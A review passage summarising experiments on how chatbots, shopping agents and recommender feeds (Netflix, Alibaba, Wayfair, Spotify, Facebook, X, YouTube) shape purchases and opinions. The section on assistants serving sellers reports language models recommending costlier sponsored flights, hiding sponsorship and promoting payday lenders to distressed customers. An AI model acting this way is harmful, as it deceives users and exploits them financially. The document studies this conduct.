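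The chatbots in these experiments steered people because researchers had instructed them to. In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal also tested chatbots without such instructions. They gave 265 people €15 to spend on an item of clothing from Amazon and let them keep the change. One group searched in the usual way, while the others had help from ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to promote more expensive items. People who used a chatbot spent more than those who didn't, and with the modified ChatGPT the average difference was over a euro. The clothes they bought did not have better customer ratings.

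Zac and Gal attribute the extra spending partly to the range of products people saw. Amazon's search tends to favour bestsellers, whereas the chatbots favoured established brands, which often cost more. The chatbots could raise spending this way without a sponsor or an intention to persuade. Star ratings are also a crude measure of quality, and some buyers may have been happy to pay more for a shirt from a familiar brand. People using chatbots found the task harder than the search group did. They also reported less trust, so greater trust can't explain why they spent more.

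### Assistants that serve the seller as well

A company that offers an assistant can give it standing instructions that customers never see. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Princeton and the University of Washington tested what 23 language models do when such instructions create a conflict of interest. They told the models that they were assistants on a travel site with sponsoring airlines. An invented customer could take a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a comparable unsponsored one for $500 to $700. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

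Only eight did so when the customer seemed poor. Reasoning before answering widened this gap, making models 17.5 percentage points more likely to recommend the expensive flight to customers who seemed well off. When the customer asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, most models often brought up a sponsored alternative, and GPT-5.1 did so up to 94 per cent of the time. The models stated no false facts about the flights, but when they brought up a sponsored alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65 per cent of the time on average.

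Instructions to act only in the customer's interest made many models recommend the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often. A company therefore can't assume that such an instruction will reduce sponsored recommendations.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests on ten models that anyone can download and two from OpenAI. On average, the downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time and the OpenAI models 53 per cent. When the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1 per cent and zero respectively, probably because a table puts the two prices side by side. Asking for a table takes little effort, but customers have to think of doing it.

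A table is less help to someone who shouldn't buy any of the products on offer. When instructed to promote payday lenders, the ten downloadable models did so in 958 of 1,000 replies to a customer in financial distress, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. Maier and his co-authors counted these replies by keyword search, which can also pick up warnings, but a manual check suggested that few of the replies were warnings. They also found that flaws in a test's setup can distort the measurements. In an early version of their flight test, the output limit for the model that graded the replies was too short for it to finish its answers, and the sponsored rate came out at 4.7 per cent.

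Advertisements can influence a model's recommendations even when they are clearly labelled. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, reports a test of 12 models on 33 cases written by doctors. Showing the models a labelled advertisement for a drug raised the share of responses choosing that drug from 35 to 47.6 per cent.

### Agents that choose and buy

Some customers may hand over the whole purchase to an agent, a program that looks through a shop and buys for them. Sellers then need to influence the software rather than the customer.

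For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They varied the prices, ratings, labels and positions at random and asked agents to choose something suitable for a typical person. All three main models they tested preferred the top row, but each favoured different columns. The researchers' estimates imply that GPT-4.1 was almost nine times as likely to choose a product in the top left corner as an identical one in the bottom right. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

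The agents avoided products marked "Sponsored" and favoured those the shop had marked "Overall Pick". When products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper one about 9 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 bought a particular Fitbit watch in 45 per cent of trials, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it in about 25 per cent, so a customer who gives no further instructions may get a different watch depending on which agent she uses. Results for particular models date quickly, since an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top.

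Sellers can exploit such habits. Allouah's team had another program rewrite product descriptions to appeal to the agents, and one rewrite significantly increased the product's sales in a quarter of the tests. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) proposes measuring this kind of influence in money. If an agent picks a $23 kettle with a marketing phrase as often as an identical $20 kettle without it, the phrase is worth $3 to the seller. The phrase affects the agent's choice like a $3 discount, but the buyer never sees this and still pays the full price.

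An agent can also steer customers by the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) explores this with simulated shoppers. For example, a phone-buying agent that asked about cameras but never about battery life could follow the customer's answers faithfully and still favour one maker. No real customers took part, so the test can't show whether they would notice the missing question.

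### Advertising in the assistants people use

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By August it had launched them in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says that labelled advertisements appear below answers for adults on the free plan and on Go, a cheaper paid plan. Free users can avoid them by accepting fewer messages and features. The system matches advertisements to the conversation and, if the user allows personalisation, to past chats. It doesn't place them near discussions of health or politics.

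*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) lists other companies' advertising policies. Google shows advertisements around the AI Overviews that summarize results at the top of its search pages, and in some markets within them. Microsoft places advertisements in Copilot, separate from the answer. Anthropic says that Claude will carry no advertisements and that advertisers won't influence its answers. Some companies also want customers to complete purchases in the chat. OpenAI announced Instant Checkout, a service for this, in September 2025.

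None of these companies says it instructs its assistant to argue for sponsored products. OpenAI says advertisers can't alter ChatGPT's answers and the model can't see an advertisement unless the user asks about it. If so, its system is closer to the placement groups in the e-book experiment than to the group in which 61 per cent chose a sponsored book. That figure shows what a company could achieve by changing its assistant's instructions, not what ChatGPT does now. Customers would struggle to notice such a change, since few participants recognised the persuasion even when it was most open.

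The experiments with human shoppers also lasted a single session. Over months, customers might trust an assistant more and check its advice less, or they might become suspicious after a few bad purchases. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) cites an experiment in which disclosing advertising made people see an AI as less neutral and trust it less. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its advertisements had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but gave no figures.

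## Field experiments on what people watch, listen to and buy

Streaming services and shops can test a recommender on millions of customers, who spend their own time and money and usually don't know they are in an experiment. Some customers keep the usual recommendations while others get simpler ones, such as a list of bestsellers, for periods ranging from a few hours to two years. The companies' employees co-wrote several of the published studies.

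### How much Netflix's recommendations add

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much less people would watch if Netflix replaced its recommender with a simpler one. The researchers used 35 days of viewing in early 2025 by about two million American members, who had about 7,000 titles to choose from. They built a model of how members choose and used it to simulate different home pages, without Netflix actually replacing its recommender.

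In the model, each member picks one title a day or watches nothing. A title's appeal depends on how well it fits the member's tastes, whether it has a prominent place on the home page, and chance. The software infers tastes from the sequence of titles the member has already watched. Netflix recommends titles to people who will probably like them, so someone who watches a recommended thriller might have watched it anyway. Netflix also makes small random changes to its recommendations to learn about its members, and the researchers used these to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of taste. After accounting for the information the recommender used, they treated the remaining differences in what Netflix showed members as accidental.

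The main estimates therefore rest on observational data. If the recommender responded to something the model missed, the estimates would attribute some viewing to the home page that was due to taste. The researchers checked for such errors with a randomised experiment. For each of eight groups of about a million members, Netflix made one type of title, such as films or unscripted shows, more prominent and other titles less prominent. After five weeks, the researchers measured what members had watched instead of the less prominent titles, including whether they had watched nothing. The results had a correlation of 0.86 with the model's predictions. But the experiment changed the home page only about as much as Netflix's routine tests do, so it is weaker evidence about what would happen if the company replaced the whole system.

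| Replacement for the current system | Change in engagement | Change in concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

Engagement here is the chance that a member watches anything on a given day. It falls by only 16 per cent with random titles, partly because members can still search and partly because the simulation kept the row of programmes they had already started. The researchers think the true losses would be larger, since members would come to trust a worse home page less. The simulation's matrix factorisation was a basic version that Netflix never used, so the 4 per cent figure is only a rough guide to the company's gains from newer methods.

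The concentration measure adds up the squares of all the titles' shares of viewing. It would be 0.5 if two titles each had half the viewing, and 0.1 if ten each had a tenth. By this measure, the current system spreads viewing almost as widely as random recommendations would. However, the Gini coefficient, which measures how unequal the titles' shares are, changed by no more than 1.1 per cent in any simulation. The current system's apparent advantage therefore depends heavily on the choice of measure.

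Five of the six authors worked for Netflix and had a financial stake in the company, and the sixth, Guy Aridor, was a paid contractor. They make no precise claims about how much the recommendations benefit members, because their model doesn't establish why a recommendation makes people more likely to watch.

### Matching or pushing

A recommender could increase viewing by finding the people who would enjoy a title, or by getting people to watch whatever it shows them. To compare these two effects, Zielnicki and colleagues asked why someone is more likely to watch a title Netflix has recommended to them than an average member is to watch it without a recommendation. The invented numbers below, which roughly reproduce their results, show how many people in each group of 1,000 would watch a title on a given day.

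| | Without a recommendation | With a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 average members | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 members Netflix would choose | 16 | 30 |

The gap is 29 viewers, between the 1 average member who watches without a recommendation and the 30 chosen members who watch with one. Selection accounts for 15 of the 29, because 16 of the chosen members would watch without a recommendation, compared with 1 of the average members. Exposure accounts for 2, because a recommendation adds 2 viewers among average members. Targeting accounts for the other 12, because a recommendation adds 14 viewers among the chosen members instead of 2. In the actual estimates, selection made up 51.3 per cent of the gap, targeting 41.9 per cent and exposure 6.8 per cent.

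These figures suggest that the system works more by matching titles to members than by making titles prominent. A recommendation added more viewers among the members chosen for it than among average members, whereas the gains would have been similar if a prominent position were enough to make people watch. Exposure roughly tripled an average member's chance of watching a title, but from a very low level. Moderately popular titles gained most from targeting. In Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (2026), Aridor describes these as titles with "very strong niches", which many of their potential viewers wouldn't find on their own.

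Selection reflects viewing that would have happened anyway, so only about half of the gap is extra viewing caused by the recommendation. A less reassuring explanation for targeting is that the system may have learned who is easily tempted. The model can't show whether this is so, because it assumes that a recommendation increases a title's appeal by the same amount for everyone, and that people respond differently only because their tastes and alternatives differ. Those tastes are also estimated from past viewing, which earlier recommendations had influenced.

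A trial on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't show them, gives a better idea of why people follow recommendations. For each of over 1,000 users, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, randomly divided the 750 films that the site rated most suitable into three groups. For six months, the site recommended films from the first group only. Surveys asked users about films from the first and second groups, which made them think about films in the second group without a recommendation. Users received neither recommendations nor survey questions about films in the third group.

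Users watched 1.2 per cent of the films the researchers left alone, 1.4 per cent of those that appeared only in surveys and 3 per cent of those in the recommended group. Recommending a film thus had a much larger effect than reminding users of it in a survey, though a survey question may be a weaker reminder than a place on the home page. The researchers also found evidence that recommendations informed people. Users had said how good they expected the unseen films to be and how sure they were. When they were unsure, a recommendation made them surer and moved their expectations towards the site's prediction. It also raised the chance that they would look up the film's details from 1.2 to 5.7 per cent, while a survey question made no difference.

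In this trial, recommendations worked more like advice than pressure, and users often checked them before following them. Still, the laboratory experiments on anchoring showed that even invented predictions can influence people's ratings, so users may move towards a prediction whether or not it is accurate. There was little sign in the trial that recommendations by themselves changed tastes. Watching a film changed what people expected of similar films, but a recommendation had no detectable effect on those expectations.

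### Shops that switched personalisation off

In a trial with 555,800 customers, the Chinese shopping company Alibaba stopped using personal data on its home page for some of them. CKGSB (2024), a business school where one of the researchers works, reports that the number of different products recommended fell from 4 million to about 280,000, and that the top 1,000 filled 90 per cent of the recommendation slots. These customers looked at a third fewer products. According to USC Marshall's *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), click-through fell by 75 per cent and purchases by 81 per cent.

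Some of these customers went looking for products themselves. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search*, found that people with impersonal recommendations used the search box more and bought more through it, which made up for part of the loss. The response varied between types of product:

- The home page showed about 90 per cent fewer products in categories such as clothing. Customers looked at 9 per cent more of these products through search.
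- It showed four times as many groceries and pieces of furniture. Customers also looked at 20 per cent more of these through search.

Yuan and colleagues explain the clothing result as demand fulfilment, in which people already want something and search for it if the home page doesn't show it. Clothing customers searched more only in categories they had already shown an interest in, and they typed longer, more specific queries. The grocery result looks more like demand formation, in which people start to want something because they have seen it. Grocery customers used more general search terms, as people might when they have only a vague idea of what they want.

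The clothing result is reassuring for autonomy because it shows that many customers had their own aims and could pursue them without the recommender's help. The grocery result is evidence that a shop can influence what people look for, even without personal data. But seeing rice may have just reminded someone that she had run out, and researchers can't tell from search records whether a customer was reminded of a need or developed a new want.

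Korganbekova and Zuber (2024) report in *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* that the Alibaba trial lasted only seven hours. Their own trial, at the American furniture retailer Wayfair, where Zuber works, ran for two years and included 9 million consumers. One group saw products ranked according to their browsing history, so someone who had clicked on blue dining chairs would see blue chairs near the top when she returned. The other group always saw bestsellers first.

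The effects at Wayfair were much smaller than at Alibaba. Among some 635,000 people who looked at dining chairs, personalisation increased the number of purchases by 2.4 per cent and revenue by 2.1 per cent, with no detectable change in the number of clicks. Much of the difference may be because Wayfair's customers had typed a search or chosen a category before they saw a ranking, whereas Alibaba had to guess what visitors to its home page wanted. Shoppers in Wayfair's personalised group were also slightly less likely to use filters, and they seemed to take 3.6 per cent fewer days to buy, though that estimate is imprecise.

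Regulators worry that shops might use personalisation to steer people towards higher-margin products. Buyers in the personalised group chose products that cost 0.5 per cent more, but Wayfair's profit per buyer was not detectably higher. In an earlier analysis of a Wayfair experiment, *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024) found that the ranking algorithm gave some weight to profit, but estimated that shoppers were still substantially better off with it than with a list of bestsellers.

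### Why individual and collective diversity can move in opposite directions

Consumption diversity is how widely choices are spread over the available items. It can rise for each person while it falls for the population, as in this example adapted from *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues. Four people each listen to two podcasts.

| Listener | Following their own interests | Following a shared list |
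|---|---|---|
| Ana | Comedy, comedy | Comedy, news |
| Ben | News, news | Comedy, news |
| Cleo | Sport, sport | Comedy, news |
| Dan | History, history | Comedy, news |
| **Categories per person** | **1** | **2** |
| **Categories in the whole group** | **4** | **2** |

If the listeners switch from their own interests to the shared list, each person's choices become more varied, but everyone ends up with the same two categories. If they switch from the shared list to personal recommendations, each person's choices narrow while the group's become more varied.

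Spotify's listeners changed in the second way. Holtz and colleagues studied 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, the app's home screen offered each of them ten podcasts. Some saw the ten most popular among users of the same sex, age group and country, and others saw ten that software chose based on their taste in music.

Personalisation increased the number of podcasts played per user by 28.9 per cent. All of the increase came from people who would not otherwise have tried one. Those who would have listened anyway played slightly fewer. The range of categories each of them heard also narrowed by about 11 per cent, on a measure that is highest when someone divides their listening evenly among many categories. Listeners' choices became about 6 per cent more different from those of other listeners.

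The personalised group also played about 10 per cent more podcasts from other parts of the app, such as the search page and their libraries, and their choices there were slightly less varied. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations might affect people's preferences. A simpler possibility is that people found a series on the home screen and later returned to it through their library. Most of the differences between the groups shrank quickly after the two weeks, and some disappeared. This suggests that the recommendations changed what people played more than what they liked, although two weeks with an unchanging list of ten podcasts is a weak test.

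Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, report an experiment at a large North American retailer with 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. Some customers saw suggestions based on what other people had bought ("people who bought this also bought"), some saw suggestions based on what others had viewed, and the rest saw none. Both kinds of suggestion concentrated total sales on fewer products, especially the kind based on purchases. Yet the variety that each customer bought sometimes rose. Customers explored new types of product, but similar customers explored the same ones.

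Obscure products sold more with recommendations than without, but popular products gained even more. If sales of an obscure lamp rise from 10 to 12 while those of a popular one rise from 90 to 120, the obscure lamp sells a fifth more, but its share of their combined sales falls from 10 to 9 per cent. Its maker and buyers may be better off even though the market has become more concentrated.

Holtz and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Lee and Hosanagar's because the two studies used different algorithms, settings and measures, with one team counting categories and the other counting products. The studies also had different comparison groups. Spotify compared personal recommendations with a popularity list, which draws everyone towards the same few items. Lee and Hosanagar compared recommendations with none, so the customers in their comparison group were already finding products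 in more varied ways.

The other shop trials fit this explanation. Alibaba's recommendations became far more concentrated when the company stopped personalising them. At Wayfair, sellers with below-median revenue earned 20 per cent more when rankings were personalised instead of based on bestsellers. The type of algorithm probably matters too. In the Netflix simulation, matrix factorisation concentrated viewing almost as much as a popularity list did. In mathematical models, recommenders can make a population's choices more uniform, but whether a real one does depends partly on what people would use instead.

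Neither kind of diversity directly measures autonomy. A jazz lover who switches from a popular playlist to only jazz has narrower habits, but she may be governing her choices better than before.

### What engagement and purchases leave out

These trials give useful evidence about people's options. Personal recommendations helped customers find products that a bestseller list would have ranked too low to notice, and customers who lost the recommendations could partly make up for them by searching. It is much harder to tell from behaviour whether people endorsed their choices.

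Donnelly and colleagues measured the benefit to shoppers as consumer surplus, the value buyers get from a product beyond the price they pay. A shopper who would have paid $400 for a chair that cost $350 has a surplus of $50. Researchers can't observe the $400, so they estimate it from what people search for and buy at different prices. This method assumes that choices reflect what people value, which is safer to assume for dining chairs that cost hundreds of dollars than for a programme that costs a subscriber nothing extra.

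Korganbekova and Zuber found that shoppers with personal rankings had 2 to 4 per cent higher odds of buying again from the same category a month or more after their first purchase. They take this as a sign of satisfaction, since people often buy one or two chairs to try before they complete the set. But these shoppers were still seeing personal rankings when they came back, so the rankings may have prompted some of the later purchases.

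Their paper also reports a 10 per cent fall in returns, but only among people in the personalised group who bought something the system had picked for them. Those in the same group who bought other products returned them about as often as the comparison group did. Shoppers decided which kind of product to buy, so the difference may reflect the kind of people who choose from the top of the page, and it is not good evidence that personalisation made people happier with what they bought.

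Viewing data has no equivalent of returning a purchase. The closest is cancelling a subscription, but that is a judgement on the whole service, and someone might keep Netflix for its films while wishing she watched less of it. The researchers in these trials did not ask people afterwards whether they were glad of their choices.

Past engagement can also be a poor guide to what people would choose from a different selection. *Designing Inclusive Platforms* (2025) describes an experiment in six countries in which Pinterest, a site where people collect pictures, suggested pictures with a more balanced range of skin tones. Engagement with the previously under-represented pictures rose by 15 per cent, and overall activity on the site didn't change. If Pinterest had looked only at earlier clicks, it might have concluded that its users had little interest in pictures it had seldom shown them. But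 people may click on a certain share of whatever appears, so the increase doesn't prove that they had wanted a more varied selection all along.

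## Field experiments on news feeds and opinions

Trials on streaming services and shopping sites mostly record what customers do. News feed researchers have also surveyed people about politics before and after changing their feeds, which measures opinion independently of the feed. Several of these experiments measured affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. Participants usually rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100.

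### Turning off the ranking on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on experiments with consenting users. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), by Andrew Guess and colleagues, describes an experiment that replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for three months, with more than 20,000 participants on each platform. Users given the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts. But the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or affective polarisation.

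A second experiment kept the ranking but changed whose posts it favoured. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, describe how they moved posts from friends, groups and pages that shared a user's politics further down the feed. Among 23,377 users, such posts made up 53.7 per cent of what the comparison group saw and 36.2 per cent of what the treated group saw. The posts that took their place came more often from sources with no clear leaning than from the other side. None of the eight attitudes that the researchers had chosen in advance changed measurably. People also reacted to a larger share of the like-minded posts that still reached them. In a third experiment, reducing the number of reshared posts made no difference to attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

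One reason may be that Facebook users see little politics. Nyhan and his co-authors found that political posts made up 6.9 per cent of what the median user saw, so even a large change to the feed altered only a small part of people's political reading.

In a 2024 letter to the journal *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues questioned whether the comparison group in the chronological-feed experiment saw Facebook's normal ranking. They pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed the ranking around the election, while the experiment was running, in ways that reduced misinformation. This matters most for the finding that the ranked feed contained less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, which might not hold in ordinary times. The experiment could also have missed an effect of the usual ranking on attitudes, because it partly compared the chronological feed with the changed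 one, but the letter isn't evidence that such an effect exists.

The academics who worked with Meta took no payment from the company, controlled the analysis and the text, and could publish whatever they found. Still, Michael Wagner, who observed the project as an outsider, called the arrangement "independence by permission", since the research was possible only with Meta's consent.

### Turning the ranking on at X

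Most Facebook and Instagram users had been reading ranked feeds for years before these experiments, so Guess and his co-authors could test the effect of leaving a ranked feed but not the effect of turning one on. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*.

In 2023, X let its users choose between a ranked feed, which was the default, and a chronological one. Gauthier and his co-authors recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, without involving X, and randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 who completed the final survey, about three-quarters had previously used the ranked feed and the other 1,206 had used the chronological one. Roughly half of each group had to switch feeds.

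| | Chronological throughout | Chronological, then ranked | Ranked throughout | Ranked, then chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considered investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Unfavourable view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

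The first row shows the average share of a person's policy priorities that were typically Republican, such as immigration and crime. The other rows show percentages of people. The last row covers only the 2,387 participants who let the researchers see which accounts they followed.

The researchers combined all the questions about policy and current events into a single index. Turning the ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.21. This is a small shift, enough to move the median participant past about 5 per cent of the others.

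Turning the ranking off had almost no effect. The estimated shift was 0.02 standard deviations, also in the conservative direction, and could easily be due to chance. The group that turned the ranking off was three times as large as the group that turned it on, so the researchers would probably have detected a shift of 0.12 back towards liberal positions. Neither change detectably affected which party people identified with, their affective polarisation or their wellbeing.

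The results seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. Democrats' views hardly moved, even though the ranking raised the conservative share of the political posts they saw from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent, compared with a rise from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent for Republicans and independents. A post is probably more persuasive to people who are already inclined to agree with it.

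In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, notes that people changed their positions on particular issues but not their political identity. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues that a system designed to raise engagement could favour a different side in another country, depending on which posts attract the most attention there.

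### How far to trust the result

About 85 per cent of participants said they used their assigned feed always or most of the time, and the researchers observed 89 per cent compliance among people who installed a browser extension that recorded their setting. The main estimates compare participants by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they used it, so they slightly understate the effect of switching feeds. The results were very similar when the researchers adjusted for this.

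About a fifth of participants dropped out before the final survey. People who had to switch feeds dropped out slightly more often than those who didn't (22.7 versus 20.9 per cent). This could bias the results if, for example, liberals who disliked the ranked feed were especially likely to leave. The researchers calculated how much the dropouts could have distorted their estimates and concluded that they didn't explain the findings.

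The larger uncertainty is that people who began on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default. They were also older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on characteristics like these, and turning the ranking on still had a different effect from turning it off. But they acknowledge that the groups may have differed in ways they didn't measure, such as how much control people want. If people who value control react more strongly to a ranked feed, the difference in effects would partly reflect personality rather than the order in which people used the feeds.

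### The accounts people kept

The browser extension also recorded the first 100 posts that each participant would see in each feed. News organisations supplied 26.7 per cent of posts in the chronological feed and 11.3 per cent in the ranked one. The share from political activists was higher in the ranked feed, at 27.3 per cent compared with 21.5, and the share from entertainers rose even more. Conservative posts increased from 14.6 to 17.1 per cent, while liberal posts, which were more common in both feeds, increased by one percentage point.

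When people turned the ranking on, they saw posts by activists they had never chosen to follow. Some then followed these accounts, especially conservative ones. Because a chronological feed shows posts from every account a person follows, these choices would affect what people saw even if they turned the ranking off again. By the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had turned the ranking on than in those of people who had to stay on the chronological feed. People who turned the ranking off did not significantly change the kinds of account they followed.

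This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The experiment didn't turn the ranking on for anyone and then turn it off again, so the evidence that its effects last comes from comparing different people. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of the participants who started on the chronological feed. In the table, the share who followed any conservative account was less than four percentage points higher among those who turned the ranking on, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the change in opinion was due to these accounts. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), from the University of St. Gallen, where Hodler works, describes the difference between turning the ranking on and off as "very surprising at first", so the researchers probably developed the explanation after seeing the result.

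Ranking affects who gets noticed even among the accounts people follow. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions* estimates that without ranking, people would engage less on average but spread their attention more evenly across those accounts.

### Why turning a ranking off can miss its effects

Suppose a woman follows no activists. Her ranked feed starts showing her ten activist posts a day, and she follows some of the people who wrote them. After a few months she sees fifteen activist posts a day, ten from accounts she now follows and five that the software adds. If an experimenter then switches her to a chronological feed, the number will fall to ten. An experiment that started before she used the ranked feed would have recorded a rise from zero to fifteen.

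A user's opinions might also last even if she unfollowed every activist, because an argument can continue to persuade her long after she reads it.

The results from X therefore make the Facebook and Instagram results harder to interpret. Ranking may have influenced users years earlier in ways that three months of chronological order couldn't undo, or it may never have had much influence on their politics. An experiment that only turns the ranking off can't distinguish these possibilities. Differences between the platforms could also matter, since about half of the posts on X were political in either feed, far more than on Facebook. The effect on X, 0.12 standard deviations, was also small enough that some of the Meta experiments might not have detected one like it. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of that size or larger.

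Experiments in which people quit Facebook are a useful comparison because quitting also removes the accounts they follow. Gauthier and his co-authors point out that quitting reduced political polarisation in one such experiment in 2018. In another in 2020, quitting seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the result did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance.

A better test would randomly divide people who had never used a ranked feed into three groups. The first would never turn the ranking on, the second would keep it on, and the third would turn it on for some months and then off. If the third group still differed from the first group several months after turning the ranking off, that would be direct evidence of a lasting effect.

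### Moving hostile posts up or down

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of moving only one kind of post, whereas turning a ranking on or off changes many things at once. Its 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension that rearranged X's ranked feed as it loaded. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and labelled a post hostile if it expressed at least four of them.

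The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with the feeds unchanged for the first three. The extension then pushed hostile posts far down some people's feeds, so that they saw about 91 per cent fewer than a comparison group. For others, it inserted hostile posts that matched their own politics. Piccardi and colleagues found that, at the end, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Each change is roughly what three years of rising hostility between American parties would produce. The true effects could be close to zero or about twice as large as these estimates.

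In this experiment, removing an influence had about as much effect as adding it, unlike in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues. Feelings towards a party may depend on what someone has read that week, whereas a view about immigration or the war in Ukraine, once formed, may last without further reading. The final survey came a day after the experiment ended, so it doesn't show how long the feelings lasted. Effects on anger and sadness were detectable while people were reading but not in the final survey.

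In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested a similar approach for longer. For six months around the 2024 election, 9,386 people used an extension that could change their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. Five versions used different methods, such as promoting compassionate posts or adding news from reputable sources. On average, these versions narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by 1.5 degrees, partly by making people cooler towards their own side. The extension worked only on computers, not phones, which may have weakened the effect.

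Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on social media. The decline was largest among those who saw added news and those who saw posts that challenged political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that people can find negative news and challenges to their assumptions unpleasant, and that the new posts may have replaced ones they valued. Time spent fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit but rose on X by about 20 seconds a day, so a company needn't lose much of its users' time by making its feed less hostile. The researchers measured opinions while the extension was still running, so this experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasts either.

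### Slanted recommendations on YouTube

Critics of YouTube have claimed that its recommendations draw viewers towards extreme opinions. Audits can show what the site recommends, but not whether watching those videos changes anyone's mind. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They ran four experiments, with 8,883 people in total, on an imitation of YouTube that used real videos and real recommendations.

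In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. For some people, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched, while others saw an even split. The slanted lists changed what people chose. Among participants with conservative views on the issue, the share of liberal videos they chose was 12 percentage points lower with slanted lists, about the difference that picking at random from each list would produce.

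Participants' opinions hardly changed. In most comparisons the researchers detected no effect on attitudes, and the two exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos and could not choose their own. Sequences that became more extreme changed opinions no more than sequences that stayed at the same level. The method could detect persuasion, since moderates assigned conservative videos ended up with slightly more conservative views than moderates assigned liberal ones.

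These results are good evidence against the idea that slanted recommendations quickly radicalise ordinary viewers. But people watched for only 23 minutes on average, and the recommendations didn't adapt to their past viewing. Liu and colleagues say that years of use could still have an effect, and that short exposure could affect a small number of susceptible people. They also describe an experiment by Muhammad Haroon and colleagues on the real YouTube, with over 2,000 frequent users. Nudges led people to watch more balanced news but didn't detectably change their attitudes.

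### Whether the influence was imposed or chosen

The experiment on X is hard to fit into any theory of autonomy that divides influences into those a person chose and those someone else imposed. Participants who followed conservative activists did so voluntarily, and they could see the names, read the posts and unfollow the accounts at any time. But they chose from accounts the software showed them, and some would have followed different accounts under a different ranking. The accounts they followed then determined much of what they read, even in a feed without ranking.

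The same is true of many ordinary influences. A student who joins a debating club because her roommate takes her to a meeting may keep her new friends and opinions for life, and few people would say the roommate had taken away her autonomy. One difference is that the student knows how she came to join. Someone who has followed an account for two years may not remember finding it through a ranked feed, or know that the same feed showed them fewer news reports. They can look through the list of accounts they follow, but they can't learn from it what they would have chosen from a different selection.

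If a user keeps following an account she found through a ranked feed, that is some evidence that she endorses the choice. It is better evidence than a click, because she continues to see the account's posts and can unfollow it. It is not conclusive, since people leave many settings unchanged out of habit. Researchers could remind users which accounts they had found through the ranked feed, show them alternatives and ask which they wanted to keep. If most users kept the same accounts, it would be harder to argue that the ranking had imposed them.

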